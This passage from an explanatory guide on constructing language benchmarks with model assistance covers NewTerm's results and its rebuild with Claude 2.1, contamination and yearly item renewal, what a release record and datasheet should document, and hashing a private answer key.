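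The 15 main models scored an average of 57.7% on the 2022 questions and 87.1% when they also received the definition. For 2023, the figures were 66.2% and 88.0%. The newer terms were easier, even though fewer models could have been trained on them. A change in score between editions could therefore come from the words as much as from the models. Giving each model the definitions in a second run shows how much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the term.

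GPT-4 was also one of the tested models, and Deng and colleagues warn that using it to filter questions may have inflated the scores of GPT models. Using it to choose the terms probably lowered those scores, because they preferred terms whose meaning GPT-4 had failed to guess. To find out how much the choice of model for building the benchmark mattered, they had Claude 2.1 write a second set of questions for the 2022 terms.

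| Type of question | GPT-4's questions: human agreement | Claude 2.1's questions: human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cause or effect | 77.8% | 65.8% |
| Filling a gap | 85.0% | 76.7% |
| Plausible or not | 84.4% | 86.6% |
| Average | 82.4% | 76.3% |

Claude did worse mainly on the questions that took several steps to write. Deng and colleagues say the models ranked consistently across the two sets. The published averages for 15 models, without definitions, give a rank correlation of about 0.93, so the rankings were similar but not identical. GPT-4 and Llama 3-70B came first and second on both, while Baichuan-2-7B rose from ninth to fifth. GPT-4's lead was slightly larger on Claude's questions, which suggests that GPT-4 gained little from answering questions it had written itself.

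The rebuild can't show whether Claude's questions favoured Claude, because no Claude model was among those 15 models. Both sets also used the same 300 terms, so the rebuild tested the effect of who wrote the questions but not of who chose the words.

Deng and colleagues released the 2022 and 2023 editions together and planned a new one every year. Neither edition is still new to current models, whose training data extends well past March 2024, when the second edition ends. Other benchmarks also renew their items. LiveBench uses recent questions, and LiveCodeBench keeps adding programming problems.

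A word can be in use before dictionaries add it. "Stochastic parrot", one of the terms in NewTerm, comes from a 2021 paper and entered dictionaries later. A project that needs words a model has never seen should check when people first used them. Yearly renewal works for a test of new vocabulary, but a test of established rare words would need a reserve large enough to supply a fresh sample each year.

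### What to publish with the list

No defence is complete, so readers need enough information to judge the remaining risk. A useful release record would contain:

1. The exact name and version of every model, its role and the dates of use.
2. The full prompts, the settings, and whether the project used an API or a website.
3. Every candidate, including the rejected ones, with the reason for each rejection.
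4. The result of each check for each word.
5. Who reviewed which words, and what they had seen before they decided.
6. What the project knows about contamination, including what it doesn't know.

Recording how the list was made matters because commercial models can change or disappear. Conde and colleagues also note that many chat websites add hidden instructions, so results from an API are easier to reproduce.

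For the individual words, a simple table is enough. The following entries are invented and belong to a list of words that refer only to women:

| Word | Proposed by | In a dictionary | Checkers that accepted it | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waitress | Models A and B | Yes | 3 of 3 | Accept | Accept | Kept |
| nurse | Model A | Yes | 1 of 3 | Reject | Reject | Rejected: profession |
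| manageress | Model B | Yes | 3 of 3 | Accept | Reject | Rejected: archaic |

Another researcher could use such a table to restore "manageress" for a historical study, or to remove all of Model A's words before testing Model A. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak released their dictionary and frequency checks for all 429 of their words. NewTerm comes in two versions, before and after human review, so readers can see which questions the annotators removed.

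NewTerm also has a datasheet, a standard set of questions about a dataset's purpose, contents and collection. The answer about collection describes downloading dictionary pages, but readers have to check the paper to learn which version of GPT-4 wrote the benchmark questions. A project that uses a datasheet should therefore also list in it the models used and what each one did.

*PADMÉ* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge the work of AI agents, documents its construction well. It names the three tested models that helped to build it, explains what each did, and marks affected scores in the results table. A check found no systematic sign that these models favoured their own work. But the researchers had not assigned the tasks to the models at random, so differences in difficulty could have hidden an effect.

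Angulo and colleagues offer a short form to go with every reported score. It covers the groups of items tested, the effort spent on getting good answers from the model, the precautions against contamination, and whether anyone has regenerated the items. "Unknown" is a valid answer, which is sensible because outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's training data. In their audit of 41 documents from AI organisations and research papers, none addressed all five kinds of contamination, and only 13% reported the effort spent on getting answers. That percentage is approximate because the people who coded the documents often disagreed.

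Conferences and journals have their own rules on disclosing the use of models, and these can change from year to year. A team should check them before it starts, because prompts, model versions and rejected words may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

The record can also leak answers, so the private words and their key must be left out. The project can instead publish a hash of the private file, a short code computed from its contents. If the project releases the file later, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nothing has changed. The hash should cover the whole file with a long random string added, because if each word had its own hash, anyone could hash every word in a dictionary and recover the list.
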